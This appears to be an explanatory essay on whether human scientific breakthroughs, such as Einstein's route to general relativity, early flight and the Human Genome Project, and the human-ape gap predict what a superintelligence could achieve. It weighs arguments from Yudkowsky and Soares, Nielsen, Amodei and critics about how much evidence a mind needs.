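# Whether human scientific achievement predicts what a superintelligence could accomplish

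## The claim, the arguments for it and the main positions

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly all cognitive domains but is still bound by the laws of physics. Researchers and executives have predicted that such a system could cure most diseases, build factories the size of a cell, or kill everyone. People who argue about these predictions draw much of their evidence from existing examples, such as Albert Einstein reaching general relativity from little data, humans outdoing apes, and living cells containing machines that no engineer can yet build. Scientists also understand cells and the mind only in part, so a better mind may be able to do things with them that people cannot foresee.

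Whether human scientific achievement predicts what a superintelligence could accomplish is a separate question from what a superintelligence would want and when someone will build one. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly separates how much more capable than humans AI systems can become from how quickly they can do so. Someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away, or that it would be perfectly benevolent, still needs a view about what it could accomplish.

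### What the word means

Many writers start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which covers any intellect that does far better than today's ablest people at a wide range of very general mental tasks. Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

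Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence are equivalent in a practically relevant sense. But they differ when evidence is scarce. Without new data, a system that thinks as humans do, only faster, can reach only the conclusions humans would have reached from the same data, given long enough. A quality superintelligence might reach more.

Other definitions cover more than thinking. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares heads, includes economic, scientific and military capacities. The physicist Michael Nielsen adds the ability to act in the physical world, though in *ASI existential risk* (2025) he expects such systems to remain constrained by physics, biology, economics and computational complexity.

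A definition of superintelligence should leave open what a superintelligence could do. The LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* uses the word for a bundle of beliefs, including the belief that vast differences in intelligence can produce magical-seeming results very quickly. One commenter quoted Bostrom's definition and pointed out that it doesn't include vast impact. The commenter was right, because a definition that includes the ability to produce such results assumes something that has to be argued for.

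Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. Returns to intelligence are how much more a system can achieve when its intelligence rises but its data, equipment and time stay the same. The idea of returns to intelligence comes largely from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the opening passage of Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he takes the economists' idea of marginal returns to labour or land and applies it to intelligence.

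Headroom above human performance varies by task. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay that appears on the forum page *The Power of Intelligence*, argues that it may be small either because the task is so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. MIRI's writers think such cases are exceptions. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter took their basic point to be that people wrongly place skilled humans near the top of the possible range in most domains.

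Even if science could advance far beyond what humans have achieved, that does not guarantee that greater intelligence would advance it much. For example, a cure for some disease may lie far beyond present medicine, but a much smarter doctor with the same patients and instruments may get hardly any closer to it.

### Four questions inside one claim

Suppose someone says that a superintelligence could do X. The sentence is short, but a defence of it has to answer four questions:

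1. Possibility: is X physically possible at all?
2. Discovery: could any mind, however able, find the way to X?
3. Means: could it do so with the data, computing power and experiments at hand?
4. Time and resistance: could it do so soon enough, and against whatever people or circumstances stand in the way?

X can be achieved only if the answer to all four questions is yes. The probability of success is therefore the probability that X is possible, times the probability that a mind could discover how to achieve it given that it is possible, and so on for the other two questions. With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.18, even though each step is at least as likely as not.

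This arithmetic can mislead in the other direction because it applies to only one route. If many routes lead to X, as they might for "transport oxygen better than blood does", then the failure of one design is little evidence about the others.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, separates whether something is possible from whether anyone will discover it. Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a simple recipe that a bright teenager could use to build a world-destroying device with $10,000 and a month's work. The answer depends on physics and existing technology, so it is the same whether or not anyone ever builds an AI.

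One of Nielsen's examples comes from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Vonnegut imagined ice-nine, a form of water that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more of itself, so that one crystal could freeze the oceans. Nielsen is only partly reassured by the common rebuttal that the molecules in the oceans have been colliding for so long that an ice-nine crystal would already have formed by chance if it were possible. Even a moderately complicated arrangement of molecules might almost never form by chance, but a designer could make it deliberately. Nielsen also points to a real event that somewhat resembles ice-nine. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved the modern form of photosynthesis, filled the air with oxygen and very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth.

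Nielsen then asks whether a superintelligence could find a recipe for ruin, if one exists. The order matters because many readers stop listening when someone ascribes godlike powers to a machine. The oracle lets them consider what is possible before accepting any claim about what a machine could do. Nielsen allows that a superintelligence might greatly speed up science while such recipes stay undiscovered for the foreseeable future, because the gap between present human understanding and complete understanding is probably enormous. Nielsen nonetheless thinks that recipes for ruin exist and that a superintelligence could find them, but presents this as an intuition.

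The oracle's questions go a little beyond physical possibility, since they mention a price, a deadline and a teenager. Nielsen groups the remaining obstacles into three barriers. An intellectual barrier is a problem of discovery, where even a superintelligence has trouble thinking the right thoughts. Resource and experimental barriers are problems of means, such as the need for a particle accelerator or for observations that no theory can replace.

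### Flight as it looked in 1800

Heavier-than-air flight is a harmless test case because the answers are now known. By 1800 people had been going up in balloons for seventeen years, but nobody had flown in a machine heavier than air. Could a superintelligence at that time have put a person in the air on wings?

Birds are an existence proof, meaning that their existence shows that things of their kind are physically possible. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares cite birds as the reason inventors spent centuries trying to build flying machines. But a sceptic in 1800 could reasonably have doubted that the example of birds applied to people, because the heaviest flying birds weigh less than 20 kilograms. If a bird doubled in length and kept its shape, its weight would rise eightfold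 but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing would have to carry twice the load.

A short calculation closes most of that gap. In level flight, lift equals weight, so drag equals weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio. The power needed is drag times speed. A craft that weighs 340 kilograms with its pilot, flies at 13 metres per second and has a lift-to-drag ratio of six needs about 7 kilowatts, or roughly ten horsepower. These figures are close to those of the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft. An oracle would have said yes in 1800, and could have gone much further. Yudkowsky and Soares note that aircraft now carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest birds.

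Discovering a workable aircraft design was hard because almost every arrangement of wood and cloth fails to fly. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the many failed designs of the seventeenth century and earlier showed only that a working one was difficult to find. Finding one was still within human ability. In 1799 George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner, engraved on a silver disc a craft with a fixed wing for lift, separate paddles to drive it and a tail to steer it, which is recognisably the layout of an aeroplane.

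Whether the means to do X were available depends on what X is. For a glider, the wood, cloth and cord of 1800 were good enough, but the aerodynamic theory and data were not. Jean le Rond d'Alembert had shown in 1752 that the accepted theory of an ideal fluid implied no drag, which is absurd, and the figure for air pressure that the engineer John Smeaton published in 1759 was too high by about half. A better mind might have seen that the theory was useless for wings, but it would still have needed measurements. These were cheap to make, and the Wrights later made theirs in a home-made wind tunnel. A superintelligence working with a carpenter could plausibly have had a person gliding within a few years.

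Powered flight, by contrast, needed a light engine. The Wrights' engine gave about twelve horsepower and weighed around 80 kilograms, whereas a steam engine of similar power in 1800 weighed tonnes. More thought about wings would not have made engines lighter. Somebody had to make better metal, bore more accurate cylinders and find a suitable fuel.

Whether a goal can be achieved therefore also depends on the time available and the resistance it meets. Until 1800, Boulton and Watt held a patent on the separate condenser and sued rival engine builders over it, and James Watt distrusted the high-pressure steam that a light engine requires. Powered flight was surely out of reach by 1801. Whether it could have been achieved by 1840 is much less clear, and people who agree about all the physics can disagree about it. Flight also had few opponents, whereas most of the difficulty in winning a war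 comes from the opponent.

Nielsen applied the same thought experiment to nuclear weapons. He wrote on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have arrived at them by thought alone, because it would have needed many experiments and much better models before they even seemed possible. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun alone should have suggested that very large explosions were possible, since nobody could then explain what powered it. This is a good argument that a superintelligence could have suspected the possibility, but it does little to show that it could have worked out how to build a weapon, since nobody could learn from sunlight which metal to mine.

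### Three inferences

Most arguments that infer what a superintelligence could do from what already exists follow one of three patterns. People seldom write out the premises of these arguments, and the patterns look less alike when they do than they do in conversation.

One pattern runs from human discoveries to greater ones. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as an example of how much a smart person can deduce from very limited observations. The argument needs the following steps:

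1. Some people have made discoveries that others with the same evidence missed.
2. They succeeded mainly because they reasoned better, and not because of luck, timing or the work of predecessors.
3. A system can reason much better than the best human.
4. Better reasoning goes on yielding discoveries above the human range.
5. Therefore a superintelligence could make discoveries well beyond any human's from evidence already at hand.

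The issue is sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner can infer from a given amount of data. The history of science is relevant to the first two premises but much less informative about the fourth, because every case in it falls within the human range.

A different argument starts from things in nature and ends with what a designer could engineer:

1. Living things contain machines that no human engineer can build.
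2. Whatever exists is physically possible.
3. Evolution is a limited designer, so still better machines are physically possible too.
4. A superintelligence could find out how to build such machines with the means available to it.
5. Therefore a superintelligence could match living things and surpass them.

The second premise is beyond dispute and gives the argument its force. But it concerns only what is possible, while the fourth claims that a superintelligence would both discover how to do it and have the means. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work out advanced nanotechnology mostly by thinking, and the existence of the cell does not make that guess any more certain.

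The remaining pattern starts from what people do not know. Here, exploiting a domain means using a regularity in it to bring about an outcome, whether or not people know of the regularity.

1. Humans understand some domains, such as the cell and the mind, only in part.
2. These domains therefore contain regularities that humans do not know.
3. Some of the unknown regularities would give large effects to anyone who knew them.
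4. A superintelligence could find them and use them.
5. Therefore a superintelligence could bring about outcomes in these domains that humans would not foresee and might think impossible.

Nielsen gives some historical support for this pattern. Someone who had never seen fire would find it ludicrous that something could consume whatever it touches, keep itself going and destroy areas the size of countries. Such surprises don't always require new data. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, was already implicit in existing ideas about computation. Nielsen expects existing theories to contain many more emergent phenomena, meaning large-scale behaviour that follows from known laws but is hard to foresee from them.

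These are good examples of the third premise, but they are a selected sample, because nobody keeps a list of the poorly understood domains that turned out to contain nothing useful. When we don't understand a domain, we also don't know whether it contains anything to exploit.

### The main positions

Few of the people who disagree about superintelligence disagree about what physics allows. They part company over discovery, means and time.

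Yudkowsky and Soares expect greater intelligence to bring large gains in almost every domain. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) attributes to them the argument that intelligence made humans the dominant species, so a greater intelligence would take that place. They do not think they need to say how this would happen. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* they compare it to a game against the chess program Stockfish, in which anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

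Amodei also expects enormous effects, and wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". But he thinks that other factors, such as the pace of experiments and of regulators, will limit what intelligence can achieve. According to a passage that commenters quote under *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, these factors dominate at first, and intelligence gradually makes it possible to get around them, though never around physical law.

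Nielsen thinks the danger comes from the technologies that nature makes possible. If cheap, devastating technologies can be discovered, anything that greatly speeds up discovery is dangerous, including an AI that obeys its human users.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people already perform nearly as well as possible at some tasks that matter for power over the world, notably forecasting and persuasion. If so, a superintelligence could be far better than people at chess or algebra and gain little from it in politics.

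The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for expecting explosive growth, in which machines improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass humans, is weak. One reason he gives is that improvements tend to become harder to find. His argument bears more on whether a vast superintelligence will arise than on what it could do, but many of the boldest claims about its powers assume explosive growth.

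The most radical objection comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that human minds are already universal, able to understand anything that any mind could, given enough time and memory. If he is right, machines might still think faster than people or outnumber them, so Bostrom's speed and collective superintelligence would remain possible. Quality superintelligence would be impossible if it means a mind that can grasp what humans in principle cannot.

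## What famous discoveries show about how much evidence a mind needs

Einstein is the usual example of how far a mind can get with little data. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a better mind to do more with less. The history supports part of this, since by 1912 Einstein had nearly all the evidence he needed for general relativity, his theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and then lost three years to mistakes. But that evidence included two centuries of other people's measurements.

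### The argument from Einstein

In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to test general relativity. When asked what he would have done if the result had contradicted his theory, Einstein said he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Einstein's Arrogance* that this confidence was reasonable.

He counts evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of candidate theories. Picking one theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits. A test that a wrong theory has a one-in-a-million chance of passing supplies about 20 bits, which would still leave a hundred candidates. So anyone who picks out the right equations must already hold a lot of evidence, even if the choice feels like a hunch. Einstein probably had much more evidence than he needed to notice the theory, since having just enough would be an odd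 coincidence.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists who feel sure are wrong, so Einstein may have been lucky. Suppose a thousand theorists each have 17 bits of evidence when 27 are needed. Each has about a thousand candidate theories left and picks one, so on average one theorist will be right, with no more evidence than the others. A thousand guessers can therefore make up for about ten missing bits. But only a handful of people were working on new theories of gravity in 1915, so luck of this kind cannot explain much.

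In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that Einstein started from the laws physicists already knew, rather than working backwards from the orbits of planets. Einstein noticed what those laws had in common and asked what law of gravity would fit with them. Yudkowsky adds that, as far as he knows, Einstein used Mercury's orbit only to check the finished answer, and that Einstein made no mistake that new experiments had to correct.

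Yudkowsky also imagines a world without Einstein's theory, in which physicists add one correction after another to Newton's law until somebody finds the simple equations behind them all. People there would wrongly insist that no mind could have reached those equations without all the measurements. The amount of data people used to make a discovery is only an upper limit on the amount they needed.

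### How Einstein reached the theory

In the Google DeepMind paper *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses the history of general relativity to ask what machines would need to make such discoveries. The history begins in 1907, when Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity. Conversely, someone inside a closed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. This is the equivalence principle, which depends on all bodies falling at the same rate whatever they are made of. Newton had tested this with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and later experimenters had tested it to about one part in a billion.

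If gravity is like acceleration, it must bend light. In 1911 Einstein calculated that a ray grazing the Sun would turn through an angle of 2GM/(c²R), or about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. He had reasoned well from a true principle, but his argument captured only the way a mass slows time. The finished theory also includes the way a mass curves space, which doubles the angle to 4GM/(c²R), or 1.75 arcseconds.

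To go further, Einstein needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had founded in 1854. Einstein did not know it, so he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich. According to Zahavy, Grossmann came very close to the right answer in 1912–13, but the two men wrongly concluded that his equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. They dropped the equations and published a different, incorrect theory in 1913.

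Einstein nevertheless came to trust the theory, and in March 1914 he wrote to his friend Michele Besso that he no longer doubted it, whatever the eclipse that August might show. The theory predicted half the correct bending of light, as his 1911 calculation had. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to measure the bending, but war broke out and Russia interned them. Einstein was about as sure of this wrong theory in 1914 as he was of the right one in 1919, so his confidence is poor evidence that he had more bits of evidence than he needed.

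Mercury's orbit was also evidence against the 1913 theory. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, mostly because of the pull of other planets. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found 38 arcseconds per century of this turning that he could not explain, which Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. Le Verrier attributed it to an unseen planet, Vulcan. Einstein and Besso calculated that the 1913 theory would account for only about 18 arcseconds, so Yudkowsky is wrong that Einstein left Mercury until the end.

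By the summer of 1915, Zahavy writes, Einstein knew that the theory failed on Mercury, could not handle rotation, and relied on a flawed argument that only its equations would work. Only the Mercury problem came from observation, and those observations were old. On this point Yudkowsky is right, because Einstein needed no new experiment to return to the right approach.

On 18 November 1915, Einstein announced that his new equations explained a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. He presented the equations in their final form a week later. They imply that an orbit turns by an extra 6πGM/(c²a(1−e²)) on each circuit, where a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how stretched it is. For Mercury this is about 5.0×10⁻⁷ radians, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 circuits it makes in a century. The formula contains nothing that Einstein could have adjusted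 to fit the observations, so the match was strong evidence for his theory.

A better mind could probably have had general relativity by 1913, because an error, not a lack of data, delayed Einstein and Grossmann. It might even have had the theory soon after 1905, when Einstein published special relativity. Whether it could have done so in 1700 is much less clear. Nobody then had the laws of electromagnetism, which led Einstein to special relativity, and Le Verrier's figure for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit rested on observations made between 1697 and 1848. Einstein had very little data on how gravity departs from Newton's law, but he could build on a great deal of other physics.

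### The eclipse and the satellite clocks

The eclipse of 29 May 1919 tested general relativity on new data three and a half years after the final equations, not eight years as the supplement states. Eight years is the gap between the eclipse and Einstein's incorrect 1911 prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the wait did not delay any real progress. That is doubtful if the wait began in 1911, because good eclipse photographs from Crimea in 1914 would have shown Einstein that his theory was wrong more than a year before he gave it up.

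The 1919 photographs agreed with the theory less closely than the supplement's word "precisely" suggests. Two of the three telescopes gave deflections of 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds. The third gave 0.93, close to the half-sized Newtonian value, and the astronomers set that result aside because the Sun's heat had apparently spoiled the telescope's focus. Yudkowsky wrote in *Einstein's Speed* that the measurement was too imprecise and had favoured Einstein essentially by luck. That seems too harsh, because astronomers who remeasured the third telescope's plates in 1979 got about 1.55 arcseconds.

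Yudkowsky and Soares argue more convincingly that Mercury's orbit had already confirmed general relativity. Scientists often refuse to count a prediction as a success if the data came first, because people can tailor a theory to facts they already know. A reasoner who doesn't do this can give old data full weight, and Einstein's formula had no adjustable parameters that he could have fitted to Mercury's orbit.

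The supplement adds that anyone with satellites could have tested Einstein's theory on clocks in less than a day, and that the first GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used the theory and one that did not. The best-known case was slightly different, since NTS-2, a GPS test satellite launched in June 1977, carried an atomic clock and a device that applied the relativistic correction when controllers switched it on. They left the device off for about twenty days and found that the clock ran faster than clocks on the ground by 442.5 parts per trillion, compared with a predicted 446.5. The difference between the clocks was about 38 microseconds a day, which atomic clocks can detect within a day. The supplement's lesson still holds, because engineers who were unsure of the theory had built a satellite that would work either way.

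But clock measurements could not have replaced the eclipse observations, because Einstein's incorrect 1913 theory predicted the same effect on clocks as general relativity. That effect follows from the equivalence principle, which both theories share. To tell them apart, someone had to measure Mercury's orbit or the bending of starlight.

### Rerunning history with language models

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could reach general relativity from the evidence Einstein had, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider version in which a committee picks a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen.

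A system with everything published by 1911 would already have the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks finding it was the hard part. He argues that a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them, because Einstein found them by imagining what a person in a falling or accelerating box would feel.

Early attempts have mostly failed. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on text from before 1900. Hla gave it the results of experiments that had puzzled physicists, as well as Einstein's thought experiment about the box. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it usually imitated the physics writing of its time. The model was so small that its failure is almost no evidence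 about a superintelligence. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists 3.29 billion parameters and 22 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. Today's large models learn from hundreds of times more text.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge leaks into the training data. Zhang reports that another team's model, supposedly limited to text from before 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

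Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues tested the opposite case, where data are plentiful. According to Zhang, they gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law, and it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each. More data does not help a learner that doesn't search for a single law to fit every case.

### Three frames of a falling apple

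Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). On a fictional Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. The code is a series of pictures from another universe, ten years apart, and after three of them people have worked out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data as well as possible. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He adds that it might do so from the first frame if that frame also showed a bent blade of grass.

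The effects of general relativity would be far too small to see in such a video. At the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's account of gravity by a fraction of roughly GM/(rc²), where M and r are here the Earth's mass and radius. This is about 7×10⁻¹⁰, or less than one part in a billion. A webcam that takes 30 frames a second records the third frame a fifteenth of a second after the first. An apple dropped at the first frame has fallen about 2 centimetres by then, and relativity changes that distance by about 1.5×10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the change is about 65 million times smaller than a pixel.

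A perfect camera would not solve the problem either, because the correction would show up as a very slightly different rate of fall, and a mind that doesn't know the Earth's mass has no expected rate to compare it with. The video does not even support Newton's inverse-square law, under which gravity weakens by only about three parts in ten million over a metre of height.

Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration". But a mind can list a hypothesis without any evidence for it. A program that writes out every possible set of equations will eventually reach Einstein's without any camera input. If the claim means only that general relativity would be on such a list, the mind wouldn't need to see the apple.

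Yudkowsky's defence relies on a simplicity prior, which gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability before the reasoner sees any data. He cites Solomonoff induction, in which a reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in its program. This would take infinite computing power, so he uses it only as a theoretical limit. He argues that the laws of physics are short, so they start with a reasonable weight. An uncompressed one-megapixel frame contains 24 million bits, far more than it takes to write down Einstein's equations, and the frames would eliminate many rivals that do not predict falling objects at all.

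However, the frames do not rule out Newton's theory. New data change the odds between two theories by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable one theory makes the data than the other does. Here the ratio is almost exactly one, because both theories predict the same pixels. Yudkowsky accepts the underlying principle, writing that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Which theory ranks higher therefore depends on their prior odds. If general relativity takes 10 more bits to write than Newton's theory, its prior odds are about a thousand to one against, and if it takes 30 more bits, about a billion to one against. Nobody knows the right figure, and it varies with the programming language.

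A defender could reply that the picture also contains light and matter, and that Einstein's theory may be the shortest one that covers gravity and light together. Einstein reached it in roughly this way, but he started from laws of electromagnetism that people had discovered with magnets and coils of wire, neither of which appears in a video of an apple. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a reply by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues more generally that the right assumptions that let a mind skip steps are themselves knowledge, which also has to come from somewhere.

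A computational physicist who writes as titotal answered the claim in 2023. Titotal allows that three frames might reveal objects, three dimensions and steady acceleration, but after that each new frame adds less. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of under three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times as hard. The apples therefore appear to fall straight down and not towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To explain the fall by attraction, the machine would have to assume an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. A bent blade of grass doesn't help, because its shape depends on a stiffness and density that the machine does not know.

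A simpler explanation, titotal suggests, is that the camera may be on an accelerating spaceship. A brilliant mind might take this as a clue, since almost exactly the same comparison led Einstein to the equivalence principle. But that mind would still need to know that all objects fall alike, whatever they are made of, which it could not learn from one apple.

The two pictures in titotal's post are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Anyone who had deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from. titotal still expects an AI with the same information as humans to work out physics far faster than they did, but not without the experiments. The falling-apple claim is therefore wrong as a claim about evidence, but this doesn't show that a superintelligence with a physics library would face the same limit.

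### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as a more practical example of how intelligent people deal with bottlenecks. The project began in 1990 to read the sequence of chemical letters in human DNA, and its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. According to the supplement, it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and did most of the mapping in its last two years with better methods and equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways to get by with fewer or faster experiments.

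The project took 13 per cent less time and cost 10 per cent less than planned. These figures understate how much the methods improved, because the planners had already counted on sequencing becoming much cheaper. The project is good evidence that clever people can greatly speed up a well-defined, repetitive task.

Using the sequence was slower. In 2000 President Bill Clinton said that it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Ten years later Nina Paynter and colleagues tested 101 genetic variants that other researchers had linked to heart disease, using twelve years of records from about 19,000 women. The variants did not improve their predictions of who would fall ill once they had allowed for ordinary risk factors. The sequence was also missing about 8 per cent of the genome, much of it highly repetitive, until 2022.

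A superintelligence would surely have learned more than biologists did from the human genome sequence completed in 2003, but the sequence does not include data on who falls ill. Researchers had to collect those data from hundreds of thousands of people, and genetic predictions of heart disease improved as the samples grew.

### Bold reasoners who were wrong

Scientists who reasoned boldly from little evidence are remembered mostly when they turned out to be right. To judge how well the method works, we would also have to count those who used it and failed, and they are rarely written about. Yudkowsky acknowledges this bias in *Einstein's Speed*, but replies that chance cannot be the whole explanation, because there are too many possible theories and Einstein succeeded several times in a row. That reply is fair, but he also guesses that at least six thousand people alive have the raw ability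 of a potential Einstein. If so, nearly all of them never make a discovery on that scale, and something besides ability must determine who does.

Le Verrier used the same method to make one correct prediction and one wrong one. In 1846 he inferred the existence of an unknown planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. He later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which astronomers searched for over decades and never found.

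Elegant theories have misled people too. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are tiny vortex rings, like smoke rings, in a frictionless fluid that fills all space. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that vortices in such a fluid last for ever, which would explain why atoms last. Different knots in the rings would explain the different elements, and their vibrations would explain the colours of light that each element gives off. The theory accounted for a lot with very few assumptions, so a simplicity prior would have favoured it. Good physicists worked on it for some twenty years, but it was completely wrong.

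Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism. He relied on mathematical elegance, as he had in 1915, but never found a theory that worked.

Kelvin's mistaken estimate of the Earth's age shows what better thinking could and could not have done. He assumed that the Earth began as hot rock and had been cooling by conduction ever since. On that assumption, its age is T²/(πκg²), where T is the starting temperature, κ measures how fast heat spreads through rock, and g is how quickly the temperature rises with depth today. With a starting temperature of about 3,900°C and a rise of one degree every 27 metres, the formula gives 98 million years. Kelvin later settled on 20 to 40 million years, but the true figure is about 4.5 billion.

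Kelvin calculated the Earth's age correctly from his assumptions, but he wrongly assumed that heat moves equally easily at all depths. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that if heat moves more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the planet could be billions of years old. Perry needed no new data for this, so a better mind could have seen it in 1862, when Kelvin first published his estimate. But Perry had only shown that the Earth could be that old. Its actual age depends on its history and can't be derived from the laws of nature alone. To find it, geologists had to measure the products of radioactive decay in rocks and meteorites, and nobody knew about radioactivity until 1896.

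## What comparisons between minds show

Einstein, Le Verrier and Kelvin all had human brains, so people who want evidence about minds beyond the human range often compare humans with apes, modern armies with older ones, or the most gifted people with everyone else. Only the comparison with apes involves a large difference between brains, and scientists disagree about what caused the gap.

### Humans and apes

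A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same parts. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, while wild chimpanzees survive mainly where humans leave them forest. If a threefold difference in brain size had that effect, a similar increase might put a machine as far above people as people are above apes. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of this argument when they say intelligence made humans the dominant species.

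The timing suggests that brain size alone does not explain the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, and for most of that time they lived in small bands with stone tools and fire. Someone who compared them with chimpanzees 100,000 years ago would have found the humans cleverer and more dangerous, but the gap in achievements would have been far smaller than it is now, even though the difference in brain size was the same.

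In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute most of the later growth in human power to culture. People copy what works from one another, make lucky mistakes and combine old ideas, so tools improve over generations even when nobody understands why they work. No living person could recreate our technology in a lifetime. In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), Henrich and Muthukrishna add that natural selection favoured the 56 billion neurons gained over the past two million years because they helped people learn from others rather than solve problems alone.

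Clever people do badly without the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. Both men ate plenty of nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the men probably skipped steps in the local preparation that protect against it. A superintelligence in their place could not have known about vitamins either, but it might have had the sense to copy the local method exactly.

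In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this account against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved and choosing a tool that would work. In the social tasks, the subjects had to copy a solution, communicate by gesture, or work out what another individual saw or intended (theory of mind). The children should have done better on every task if humans have more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if humans have a special talent for culture.

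| Average share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

These results support the cultural account less clearly than they seem to, because about half of the children's lead on social tasks comes from social learning, which each subject attempted only three times. Without it, the children average about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees 49, so the lead falls from 38 points to 20. The two groups also tied on causality overall, but chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward, while children were better at working out from a noise where a reward was hidden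 (85 per cent against 61). Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Such an ability would matter a great deal in science.

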